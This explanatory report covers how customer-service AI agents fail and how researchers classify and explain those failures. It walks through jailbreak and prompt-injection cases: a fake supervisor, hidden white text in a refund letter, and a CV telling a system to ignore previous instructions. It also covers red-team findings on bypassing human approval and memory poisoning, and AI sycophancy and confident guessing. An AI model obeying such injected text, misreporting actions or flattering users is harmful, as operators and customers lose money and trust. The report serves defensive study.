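# How conversational AI agents fail: model errors, jailbreaks and the loss of user trust

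## Conversational agents and what counts as failure

A conversational agent is a computer system that talks with a person in ordinary language and often acts for them too, for example by looking up an order, changing a booking or paying out a refund. Today's agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of writing to continue text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The organisation that deploys an agent, such as an airline, is its operator. The operator's rules on what the agent may say and do, such as the conditions for a refund, are its policy.

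Conversational agents give customers false answers, take the wrong action or none, and sometimes do what an attacker wants. These failures raise the questions of how often they happen, how they affect people's trust, and whether a loss of trust is a bad thing when the agent is unreliable.

### How the loop works

*Building effective agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes agents as typically just language models using tools in a loop, with feedback from their environment. An agent also includes an ordinary program, which assembles one long text and sends it to the model. The text opens with the system prompt, in which the operator sets out the policy and the available tools. It then includes the customer's messages, the agent's earlier replies, the results of any earlier lookups, and documents that the program has retrieved, such as a help-centre article.

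The model continues this text with either a reply to the customer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The model never accesses the booking system itself. The surrounding software runs the tool that the model names, as the software company Temporal's *Basic Agentic Loop with Claude and Tool Calling* explains. The software then adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model, and the cycle repeats until the customer's business is done.

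So the model processes the policy again at every step, which adds to the cost. In *τ-bench*, a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) found that input text accounted for 95.9% of the cost of running their agent, mainly because the policy and tool descriptions were long.

### A refund request, step by step

For those tests, Yao and colleagues wrote a complete policy for an imaginary airline. Suppose a customer writes that her plans have changed and she wants a refund for next week's flight. Under the policy, the agent must first obtain her user ID, reservation number and reason for cancelling, so it should start by asking for them. Once she answers, the model writes a tool call for the reservation details, and the program runs it. The result shows an economy ticket booked six days ago without travel insurance.

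Any ticket is refundable within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline cancelled the flight. Business tickets are always refundable. Economy tickets are otherwise refundable only if the customer bought insurance and has a health or weather reason. Her case meets none of these conditions, so the agent should decline. If she had qualified, the agent would have had to list the details of the cancellation, get an explicit yes, and only then call the cancellation tool. That call is a write action, meaning it changes something in another system.

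The cancellation tool does not check any of these conditions. The policy includes a warning about this and leaves the checking to the agent. Other rules do have a check in the code. For example, if the agent tries to charge a card that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error instead of charging it. The refund has no such check, so if the agent calls the cancellation tool, the airline pays even when the conditions are not met.

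The request can go wrong in at least five ways.

1. The agent misstates the policy. It tells the customer that she can cancel now and claim the money back within 90 days. No tool has run and the database is untouched, so the damage depends on what she does next. A false statement that a model presents as fact is a hallucination. The mistake can also run the other way, when the agent tells a customer who does qualify that she doesn't, and I would expect operators to hear less about those cases, since a customer who believes the answer has nothing to complain about.

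2. The agent refunds against the policy. It calls the cancellation tool although no condition holds. The customer is content and the airline learns of it only if somebody audits the records.

3. The agent promises a refund and never issues it. A reply and a tool call are separate outputs, and nothing in the loop forces them to match. The customer sees only the reply. A partial version turned up in the tests by Yao and colleagues in an online shop: a customer wanted a wrong address fixed in all of his orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

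4. The customer manipulates the agent. She writes that she is a supervisor, that the agent is in training mode, and that the insurance rule is off for this session. The agent cancels and refunds.

5. The agent obeys instructions hidden in a document. The customer attaches a letter that she made from a free template on a refund-claims website. The site's owner, who earns a commission on successful claims, has put a line of white text into the template, stating that the insurance check is complete and that the system should refund in full. She has no idea the line is there.

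Detecting these failures takes more than one kind of check. Yao and colleagues score a conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one and by searching the agent's messages for the required information. The database comparison catches wrongful refunds and unkept promises. Both checks can miss a false statement about the rules if the agent also gives the required information and the bookings end up right. Yao and colleagues also note that an agent can get full marks even if it breaks the policy by acting without the customer's explicit yes.

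### Errors and attacks

When an agent misreads the insurance rule, the failure is an error if nobody was trying to mislead it and a manipulated failure if somebody was. Both can leave the same cancellation and payment in the database, and sometimes the conversations look identical too. A customer who misremembers buying insurance and one who lies about it may type the same sentence, and an agent that believes either without checking the reservation has made the same mistake.

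If an airline's agent wrongly issues a refund for one in a thousand ordinary requests, the airline can estimate the yearly cost and perhaps accept it. But an attacker looks for wording that works, reuses it, and may share it, so the failure rate among honest customers is a poor guide to how often he will succeed.

Attacks differ by the route they take. A jailbreak is input from the user that gets a model to do what its training or the operator's policy forbids; the bogus supervisor is an example. An indirect prompt injection comes in through material the agent reads, such as an email, a web page or the doctored letter. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in the CV telling the system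 to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the system does so. *Not what you've signed up for* had already demonstrated such attacks in 2023, including one with instructions in the middle of a full Wikipedia article.

The attack is possible because the loop gives the model the policy, customer messages and attached letter as one sequence. As David C explains, the model only predicts the next token and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

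In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and the operator is usually the victim, but in an indirect injection the user may be a bystander or the victim. If the instruction hidden in the template had been to obtain the customer's travel details instead of a refund, she would have been the person harmed.

Security writers disagree about what "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" mean. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complains that people say "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking, and insists that the two are different. By his definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, prompt injection exploits an application that joins the developer's trusted text to untrusted input, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of software risks, classifies jailbreaking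 as a form of prompt injection. By Willison's definitions, the bogus supervisor has not jailbroken anything, because the insurance rule is in the system prompt, not the model's training. The broader sense of "jailbreak" seems more useful for customer service, since the airline loses the same fare wherever the rule was stored. But figures for "jailbreaks" in different studies may cover quite different attacks.

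### Three senses of compliance

The word "compliance" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to the agent, the organisation or the user. Policy adherence is the agent's compliance with its operator's rules. Legal compliance is the organisation's compliance with the law. User compliance means that the user follows the agent's advice or requests.

All three appear in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt trusted the answer, bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused.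 The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

The customer followed an answer from Air Canada's chatbot that differed from the airline's policy. The airline had failed in its legal duty to take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unknown whether a language model produced the answer. The case is good evidence of who pays for a false answer, but it doesn't show how often language models give one.

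The three senses can also diverge. An agent that applies an unlawful refund rule adheres perfectly to policy but puts its operator in breach of the law. If an agent grants a refund that the policy forbids, it breaks the operator's rules but probably no law. User compliance is desirable only when the advice is right, so a customer who ignores a false answer and phones the airline instead has acted sensibly.

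### Trust, reliance and calibration

Moffatt's purchase was an act of reliance based on trust. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review of research on people working with machines such as autopilots and industrial controllers, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They also report that the most widely used definition, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. For a customer using a chat agent, these two views of trust differ little, and "willingness to depend on the agent" covers both. Trust and reliance differ much more. A traveller stranded at midnight may use an agent she distrusts because nobody answers the phone, while another may trust the agent and still ring the airline out of habit. Usage figures alone are therefore little evidence of trust.

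Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Both are harmful. As an example of too much reliance, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. As an example of too little, they cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

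A fall in trust after a failure can be either harm or a correction. Suppose an agent answers 90 of every 100 refund questions correctly, but a customer assumes it gets 99 right. After she discovers a wrong answer, her estimate drops to 60. The drop from 99 to 90 is a correction that protects her the next time. The further drop to 60 is harm, because she will now wait on hold to ask questions that the agent would probably have got right. To separate the two, a study must measure the agent's reliability as well as the fall in trust.

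It also matters which tasks a person trusts the system to do. Lee and See define functional specificity as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between a system's functions. A customer who stops believing the agent about refunds but still lets it search for flights may have responded correctly, while one who gives up on the agent altogether has perhaps lost something useful.

### The kinds of evidence

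No single method covers all of this. Researchers and security bodies draw up expert classifications of what can go wrong, but these don't show how often it does. Researchers use theory to explain why a model produces false answers or lets an attack through, and so whether better engineering could be expected to remove the problem.

Benchmarks estimate how often an agent fails on ordinary requests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the common design, in which the tester supplies a policy, a database and tools, and a second language model plays the customer. The comparison is fair because every agent faces the same tasks, but the customer is artificial. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) had people play the customer in *τ-bench* conversations to measure how far their behaviour diverged from that of the simulated customers, and *Lost in Simulation*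 (2026) calls simulated users unreliable proxies for human ones. Tests with attackers measure whether someone trying to break the agent can succeed and how much effort it takes, but not how many of an operator's customers will try.

Incident reports and court rulings establish that a failure happened, what it cost and who had to pay, as in Moffatt's case. They don't provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the conversations that went well and many failures never become public. Logs and field experiments from deployed agents can provide rates among real customers, but only for the operator that collected the data and only for failures that somebody noticed.

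The best evidence of how an agent's errors affect trust comes from experiments that randomly assign people to an agent that errs or one that doesn't, then compare what they think and do. These experiments usually involve lower stakes than a real purchase such as two flights to a funeral. Surveys reach far more people and can ask about their own experiences, but they record what people say about their trust, and a stranded traveller may say she distrusts an agent while still using it.

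## How researchers and red teams classify the failures

Most published classifications of agent failures come from one of two kinds of work. Security testers attack agents and list what went wrong or plausibly could. Other researchers collect runs in which an agent failed a test task and sort them by cause. A run is the full record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result. The testers' lists cover manipulation in detail but plain error only briefly, and the lists drawn from failed runs mostly leave out attackers, so an airline that wants to know what its agent might do wrong needs both.

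### Microsoft's taxonomy and what its testers found

Microsoft's AI Red Team attacks the company's own AI products to find their weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. In April 2025, the team published a taxonomy of agent failures. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team started with failures it had found in the company's agents, had other Microsoft groups vet the list, and refined it through interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy is meant for engineers who design agents, testers who probe them before launch, and risk managers.

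In their whitepaper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, Bryan, Severi and colleagues classify 27 failure modes in two ways. Security failures compromise the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, whereas safety failures harm users or society. Each failure is also either novel, arising only in agents, or existing, found in other AI systems too but more serious in agents. Most of the novel security failures, such as an impostor taking another agent's place, require several agents working together, so they matter little to an airline with a single chat agent.

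Most of the airline's worries are among the existing failures, which include hallucination, "cross-domain prompt injection" (Microsoft's name for indirect prompt injection) and excessive agency. An agent with excessive agency makes unexpected decisions because nobody limited its powers. Bryan and colleagues illustrate misinterpretation of instructions with a hypothetical agent that deletes a whole database table when a user who is discussing one record in it asks the agent to "get rid of it".

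Bryan and colleagues also list the effects of failures. One is "user trust erosion", a loss of trust in a system or organisation that changes how the user deals with it afterwards. They name it as a potential effect of most of the novel failures, but they did not measure trust. They also do not consider that a user may have trusted the agent too much before the failure.

In June 2026 the team published a second version. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first as largely forward-looking and adds seven categories after twelve months of tests on deployed agents. Four of them concern tampered third-party components, the protocols that connect agents to tools, agents that claim false permissions from one another, and agents that operate a graphical screen. The other three apply directly to an agent that talks to customers:

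- Goal hijacking means that an attacker's instructions look like part of the legitimate task and quietly change what the agent is trying to achieve. The airline's agent might go on looking up the reservation and answering politely, but now treat a paid refund as the definition of a solved case.
- Session context contamination means that an attacker plants information early in a conversation that biases the agent later. A customer mentions in her first message that a colleague has already confirmed her insurance, and ten messages later the agent relies on it. No single message looks alarming.
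- Capability disclosure means that the agent reveals how it works, for example its tool names, the structure of its system prompt, or the conditions under which it asks for human approval. In a plain chatbot such a leak is mostly embarrassing. In an agent it can tell a dishonest customer that the cancellation tool never checks for insurance.

Bypassing human approval was the failure testers exploited most consistently. Many agents are supposed to ask a person before taking a risky step, but the testers got such steps through without a proper review. In several tests, an attack that began with outside content ended in serious harm, such as stolen data, without anyone doing anything after starting the agent. Indirect prompt injection was also common, often together with memory poisoning, in which an attacker's instructions end up in the notes an agent keeps between sessions. Session context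 contamination worked well and was hard to detect. Capability disclosure mattered mainly because it enabled other attacks, and testers often got agents to reveal their capabilities just by asking.

In the refund case, only the customer has to approve anything. Her approval protects her from an unwanted cancellation, but it doesn't protect the airline if she is the one cheating. The finding about human approval is more relevant to an airline whose staff approve refunds, or to a traveller whose own assistant makes bookings for her.

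Microsoft describes these results in phrases such as "very high frequency", without giving the number of tests or attempts behind them. The OWASP Top 10 for agentic applications, another well-known list, cannot serve as an independent check. Pete Bryan, who led the work on Microsoft's taxonomy, writes in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI* that his team helped to shape the OWASP list, so some agreement between the two is to be expected.

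### Categories drawn from failed runs

Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, built their categories by hand. They gave a GPT-4o agent 115 online-shop tasks from *τ-bench*, once each, and kept the 39 runs that failed. They added failed runs of agents that handle cloud-service incidents, browse the web or write software, for a total of 170. Annotators read the runs step by step and wrote a short note on every failure, without a fixed list of categories. They then merged similar notes into categories until new runs stopped producing new kinds of failure. They kept the categories fixed for the last 45 runs to check that they fitted new material.

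The result is nine categories of root cause, including misinterpretation of a tool's output, invention of new information, and under-specified user intent, where the agent lacks a fact it needs. Annotating a shop run took about 20 minutes and annotating the whole set took 62.5 hours, which helps explain why other researchers give the job to language models.

Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *FAMA*, wanted a classification that would tell them how to repair an agent. Their system finds the errors that a given open model makes most and then switches on only the helper programs that address those errors. Four broad categories are enough for this:

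- Domain policy violation: the agent takes an action that the operator's rules forbid, or skips a step that they require.
- Incorrect retrieval from complex tool outputs: the right information is in the tool's answer, but the agent picks out the wrong value.
- Contextual misinterpretation and hallucination: the agent gets the user's intent wrong, and for example processes a return when the user wanted an exchange.
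- Incomplete fulfilment or early stopping: the agent ends the conversation with part of the request undone.

Their definition of a policy violation assumes that the environment enforces the rules strictly. The cancellation tool in the airline tests is an exception.

Other researchers sort failures by the stage at which the agent went wrong. In *TRACE*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues analysed around 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. They distinguish action–plan, monitoring and outcome-evaluation failures. In the refund case, these would roughly be cancelling before looking up the reservation, missing an error message from the tool, and announcing a refund without checking that it went through. They link each type of failure to a skill, such as tracking the state of the task or following policy, because they want training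 methods that correct agents at individual steps.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) groups ten failure modes into reasoning, control flow and action. In a reasoning failure, the agent overlooks information, uses the wrong information or ignores an instruction. In a control-flow failure, the agent repeats steps, continues after the task is done, or stops too soon (premature termination). In an action failure, the agent chooses a tool that contradicts its own reasoning or calls the tool incorrectly, or the tool itself breaks down. Engineers need these distinctions because a missing document and a broken connection require different repairs, even if the customer sees only that her refund hasn't arrived.

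### A merged classification

Adding these lists together would not work, because they use the same words for different things. If an agent falsely tells a customer that she can cancel now and claim her money back within 90 days, Bryan and colleagues would call the statement a hallucination. Saeidi and colleagues count a commitment that contradicts the policy as a policy violation, and they group "hallucination" with misread intentions. An annotator using the categories of Barke and colleagues would have to decide whether the agent ignored the real rule or invented a new one.

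In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) collected more than sixty named failure categories from 27 papers and merged them into six clusters. They acknowledge that another team might draw the boundaries somewhat differently. One cluster, measurement validity, covers faults in the tests rather than in the agents.

The table below sorts failures by what happened to the customer or the airline, and by whether someone caused them deliberately. An auditor can often establish both from the conversation, the attached documents and the booking records, without guessing at the model's reasoning.

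| Type of failure | Definition | Example from the airline | Published categories it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | The agent presents something untrue as fact. | It tells the customer that she can cancel now and claim the fare back within 90 days. | Hallucination; invention of new information; incorrect retrieval |
| Wrong action | The agent changes something against the policy or the customer's wishes. | It refunds an uninsured economy ticket booked six days ago. | Domain policy violation; excessive agency; misinterpretation of instructions |
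| Missing action | The agent leaves out a step that it promised or that the request requires. | It promises a refund to a customer who qualifies and never calls the tool. | Incomplete fulfilment or early stopping; premature termination |
| Failure to ask or hand over | The agent guesses, acts or refuses when it needed a fact, an explicit yes or a human worker. | The customer has two reservations, and it cancels one without asking which she meant. | Under-specified user intent; domain policy violation, where the rules require the question |
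| Manipulation by the user | The user's own messages get the agent to break its rules. | She claims to be a supervisor and says that the insurance rule is off. | Goal hijacking; session context contamination |
| Manipulation through content | Instructions in material that the agent reads get it to do something that its operator or user did not ask for. | White text in an attached letter states that the insurance check is complete. | Cross-domain prompt injection; memory poisoning; goal hijacking |
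| Disclosure | The agent reveals information that the person should not have. | It tells a customer that the cancellation tool does not check for insurance. | Capability disclosure |

Some failures fit two rows. When the bogus supervisor obtains a refund, the agent has been manipulated and has also taken a wrong action. The simplest rule is to file a case under manipulation if someone meant to mislead the agent, and otherwise by its result. This rule doesn't work when intent is unclear, as when a customer wrongly says she bought insurance.

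The published lists cover failure to ask or hand over the least. Barke and colleagues come closest with their category for under-specified intent, but none of their nine categories deals specifically with escalation, the transfer of a conversation to a human worker. Classifications based on users' accounts of delegated tasks may cover this failure better. Albayaydh and colleagues cite evidence that it occurs, from a test in which models given requests with missing details tended to make up plausible values instead of asking.

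### Who assigns the labels, and do they agree?

Saeidi and colleagues use GPT-4o to label the failures. For each of the four categories, a separate copy of the model reads the failed run with a checklist of possible causes. Another copy then reads the run and the four verdicts and selects the main failure. When the researchers repeated the analysis with GPT-4.1-mini, policy violation and misinterpretation again ranked highest. This shows the labels are fairly stable, but both models come from OpenAI and may make the same mistakes.

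Language models can also supply the categories. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), models wrote a one-sentence explanation of each failure, and the researchers merged clusters of these explanations into 16 categories. Human annotators then checked the labels, and a label counted if either of two annotators could quote evidence for it. This rule misses few failures but probably lets in some doubtful ones.

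How accurately a model classifies failures depends heavily on the set-up. Bi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, correctly identified the type of failure only 18.15% of the time without their diagnostic system. Newer models may well do better.

People disagree too. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

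$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of decisions on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people who labelled agent errors agreed on 86.8% of decisions, but their kappa was only 0.472. These figures imply chance agreement of about 75%, probably because the scheme has 17 codes and most of them don't apply to most runs, so two people who leave nearly every box blank will agree on most decisions. The language model in that study agreed with the two people about as well as they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.538.

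Other teams report much higher agreement. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 runs and obtained a mean kappa of 0.89. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), two raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases, for a kappa of 0.957, which the researchers credit to categories defined by concrete, observable behaviour. Thirty cases is a small sample, but the explanation is plausible. Two auditors will find it easier to agree on whether the airline paid a refund than on whether the agent forgot the insurance rule or misunderstood it.

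The best demonstration of the problem comes from mathematics, not agents. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a language model sort the failures of twelve models, including its own, and found evidence for more than one category in 50.1% of the failures. His program gave each failure the first label that fitted. When he changed the order in which it tried the labels, one category's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, even though the answers were the same.

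Beesetty then compared the model's labels with those of native speakers of the eleven languages in his tests. The model and the speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether an answer was wrong (kappa 0.932), but hardly agreed on whether the failure belonged to that category (0.093). A second group of native speakers agreed reasonably well with the first (0.659). This suggested that the category was usable, and the model's instructions proved to be the cause of most of the disagreement. When Beesetty gave the same model the wording that the speakers had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. A chart of failure types may therefore reflect the labelling prompt as much as the agents' behaviour.

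### One mistake, several labels

Agents make classification harder because an early error can cause later ones. Suppose the airline's agent looks up the reservation and misreads the "no" under insurance as a "yes". It then tells the customer that she is covered, cancels the ticket and pays the refund. An annotator who marks every failure would record a misread tool output, a false answer and a wrongful refund, while one looking for the cause would record only the misreading. Errors can spread much further in longer tasks. *Error Trace Regression* describes how a planning error at step 3 may corrupt the next fifty steps before anything visibly fails.

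The results therefore differ a good deal depending on whether researchers count errors or failed runs. *TRAIL*, a collection of 148 runs from software engineering and information retrieval, contains 841 labelled errors, nearly six per run. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of a web and file agent, but only 52 in their 39 failed shop runs.

Researchers who want one label per run use different rules to choose it. Barke and colleagues take the earliest failure from which the agent never recovers, while Bi and colleagues take the one whose consequences best explain the bad result. Neither team automatically picks the first visible mistake, because agents often correct themselves, but the two teams could still choose different steps in the same run.

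### Why the categories give no failure rate

An airline can't tell from any of this work how often its ordinary customers will meet a given failure. Red teams concentrate on attacks that look promising, so the failures they often find may be rare among people who just want to change a flight. Researchers who start from failed runs leave out the successful ones, so their percentages are shares of failures, not of all conversations.

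Those shares also depend on the task. In the data from Barke and colleagues, missing information from the user was the root cause of a third of the shop agent's failures and none of the web and file agent's. Safety or access restrictions that blocked the agent accounted for about a fifth of the web and file failures and none of the shop failures. Bi and colleagues made one of their datasets by inserting faults into successful runs, so its mix of failures reflects their choices.

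To turn one type of failure's share of all failures into a rate, an operator must also know how often its agent fails, including failures nobody notices. Suppose that a fifth of the failures of an airline's agent are wrongful refunds. If the agent fails in one conversation in ten, the airline pays 200 wrongful refunds per 10,000 conversations. If it fails in one in a thousand, the airline pays two.

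## Why language models give false answers

Researchers have a more developed theory of false answers than of the other failures in that table. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), three from OpenAI and one from Georgia Tech, describe a small test. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

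Kalai and colleagues attribute false answers to both stages of training. Pretraining produces a base model that can only continue text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions and follows instructions. They argue that pretraining leads a model to make false statements even if every training text is true, and that many of these errors survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing.

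### Generating text and judging it

Theorists know a good deal about when yes-or-no classification must fail. Kalai and colleagues apply this knowledge by showing that a language model can also be used to judge whether a text is valid. Generating valid text must therefore be hard whenever judging validity is hard.

Take all plausible texts of some kind, such as statements about birthdays, and divide them into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model gives every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the texts in $E$. Now set a quiz in which half the items are valid texts, as common as they are in the training data, and half are random picks from $E$. Mark an item "valid" if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and "error" otherwise. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") is the share of items marked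 wrongly, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term $\delta$ measures the miscalibration of the model's probabilities, as the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often such texts occur in its training data.

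The factor of 2 arises because each false text makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the quiz. If a false text is wrongly accepted, the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears in the quiz. If a true text is wrongly rejected, the model gives it too little probability. A calibrated model still gives low-probability texts the right total as a group, but the valid ones can contribute at most $|V|/|E|$ to that total, so the rest goes to errors.

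Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too much probability overall, training could still improve its predictions by scaling all of those probabilities down. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors, but it predicts ordinary text very badly, so pretraining would not produce it.

### Facts that appear only once

No pattern connects people's names to their birthdays, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like this, the lower bound on a base model's hallucination rate depends on the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

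The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she recorded only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, the number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many facts are missing from it. A base model can only guess at those missing facts or abstain.

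The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate, sr:

$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples and $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to question $c$. With a singleton rate of 20% and perfect calibration, the bound is about 19% for a billion examples about birthdays and below 8% for a million.

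The bound is a minimum, and sometimes it is too low to be informative. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Books and articles also tend to be mentioned in several places, so their singleton rate should be low too, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles. They explain miscounted letters similarly. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counted correctly.

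The proofs assume that the training data contains no errors, that the set of plausible texts is finite, and that training questions and users' questions have the same distribution. The singleton result also assumes that each fact has one correct answer, which can be written in only one way and is chosen at random, independently of the others. Kalai and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are unrealistic, but they expect real conditions to make error rates higher.

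*Innovation* (2026) explains that under an earlier version of the theory, from 2024, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia. Taken literally, this definition would include an airline's AI agent correctly reading out a new booking reference. In the 2025 version, the definition depends on whether the statement is valid, which is much closer to what a customer cares about.

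### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training removes many false statements, including common misconceptions. Kalai and colleagues explain why others remain by looking at how developers score their models. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of guessing a date correctly. If a correct answer gets one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" gets none, guessing averages 0.1 points and abstaining gets zero. Developers use such scores to choose data, methods and models, so they may favour guessing without meaning to.

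"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The other, WildBench, gives partial credit, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer with some false details.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors.

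Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost $t/(1-t)$ points. A model whose answer has probability $p$ of being right gains by answering only if

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{that is, if } p > t$$

At $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses $0.75/0.25 = 3$ points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) An answer that is 80% likely to be right scores $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average, so the model should give it. At 70%, the average is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so the model should abstain. Ordinary accuracy scoring corresponds to $t = 0$, where wrong answers lose no points, so the model should always guess.

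Saying "I don't know" also has a downside for an airline, because an employee may have to take over. If each handover loses half a point, the agent should answer whenever $p - 3(1-p) > -0.5$, which lowers the threshold from 75% to 62.5%.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four models from 2025 under different scoring rules. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% of questions. Correct answers also fell, from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question included the scoring rule, the safeguard improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested for wrong answers. Without it, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than the zero they would have scored by never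 answering.

### What deployment adds

An airline's agent takes many of its facts from the system prompt, retrieved documents and the booking system, so it can give a false answer about something that was never in the training data.

Retrieval may return last year's baggage page or a page about cargo. The agent then repeats what the page says and gives the customer a false answer with a genuine source. Better training against guessing would not help much with an outdated page, because it is reasonable for the model to be confident in what it retrieved. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy scoring still rewards guessing when a search returns nothing useful. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes an extreme form of such guessing, citing OpenAI's tests of o3, an older model, which answered questions about deleted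 images 86.7% of the time.

The agent can also apply a general rule to a customer it doesn't cover. A traveller asks whether she can get a refund because she is ill, and the agent says yes because the policy allows refunds for health reasons. But the policy also requires insurance, which she doesn't have. The theory barely covers such cases if the missing fact is in neither the question nor the reply. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question about phones that a model answers for mobiles when the user meant landlines. Their definition of an error does not account for this kind of hidden context.

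Sometimes the policy doesn't cover the question. Suppose a customer asks whether her sister can use her ticket, and the system prompt has no rule on transfers. The training data probably contains many airlines' rules on name changes, so the model can easily produce a plausible one. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* distinguishes between hallucinations caused by unspecified or misleading prompts and those that originate in the model. An operator can fix a policy gap by writing the missing rule, but it must first know that customers are asking about it.

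Post-training can also cause sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In a common method, people compare pairs of replies, and a second model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce replies that the second model rates highly. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the training rewards agreement even when the user is wrong. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns that such training induces sycophancy, and *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found it in five deployed assistants. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that rewarding length and confidence over accuracy encourages detailed fabrications.

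An agent might correctly answer no when a customer asks "Is my ticket refundable?" but answer yes when she writes "My ticket is refundable because I'm cancelling three days ahead, right?" The agent has access to the same policy both times. A test with only neutral questions would miss this failure.

### Objections to the statistical account

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that hallucination comes from the architecture of language models and that better benchmarks cannot fix it. In its account, a model has no mechanism for detecting that an answer lacks support, and "I don't know" is a learned pattern of words like any other. If this explanation were complete, models should say "I don't know" about as often when they would have answered correctly as when they would have been wrong.

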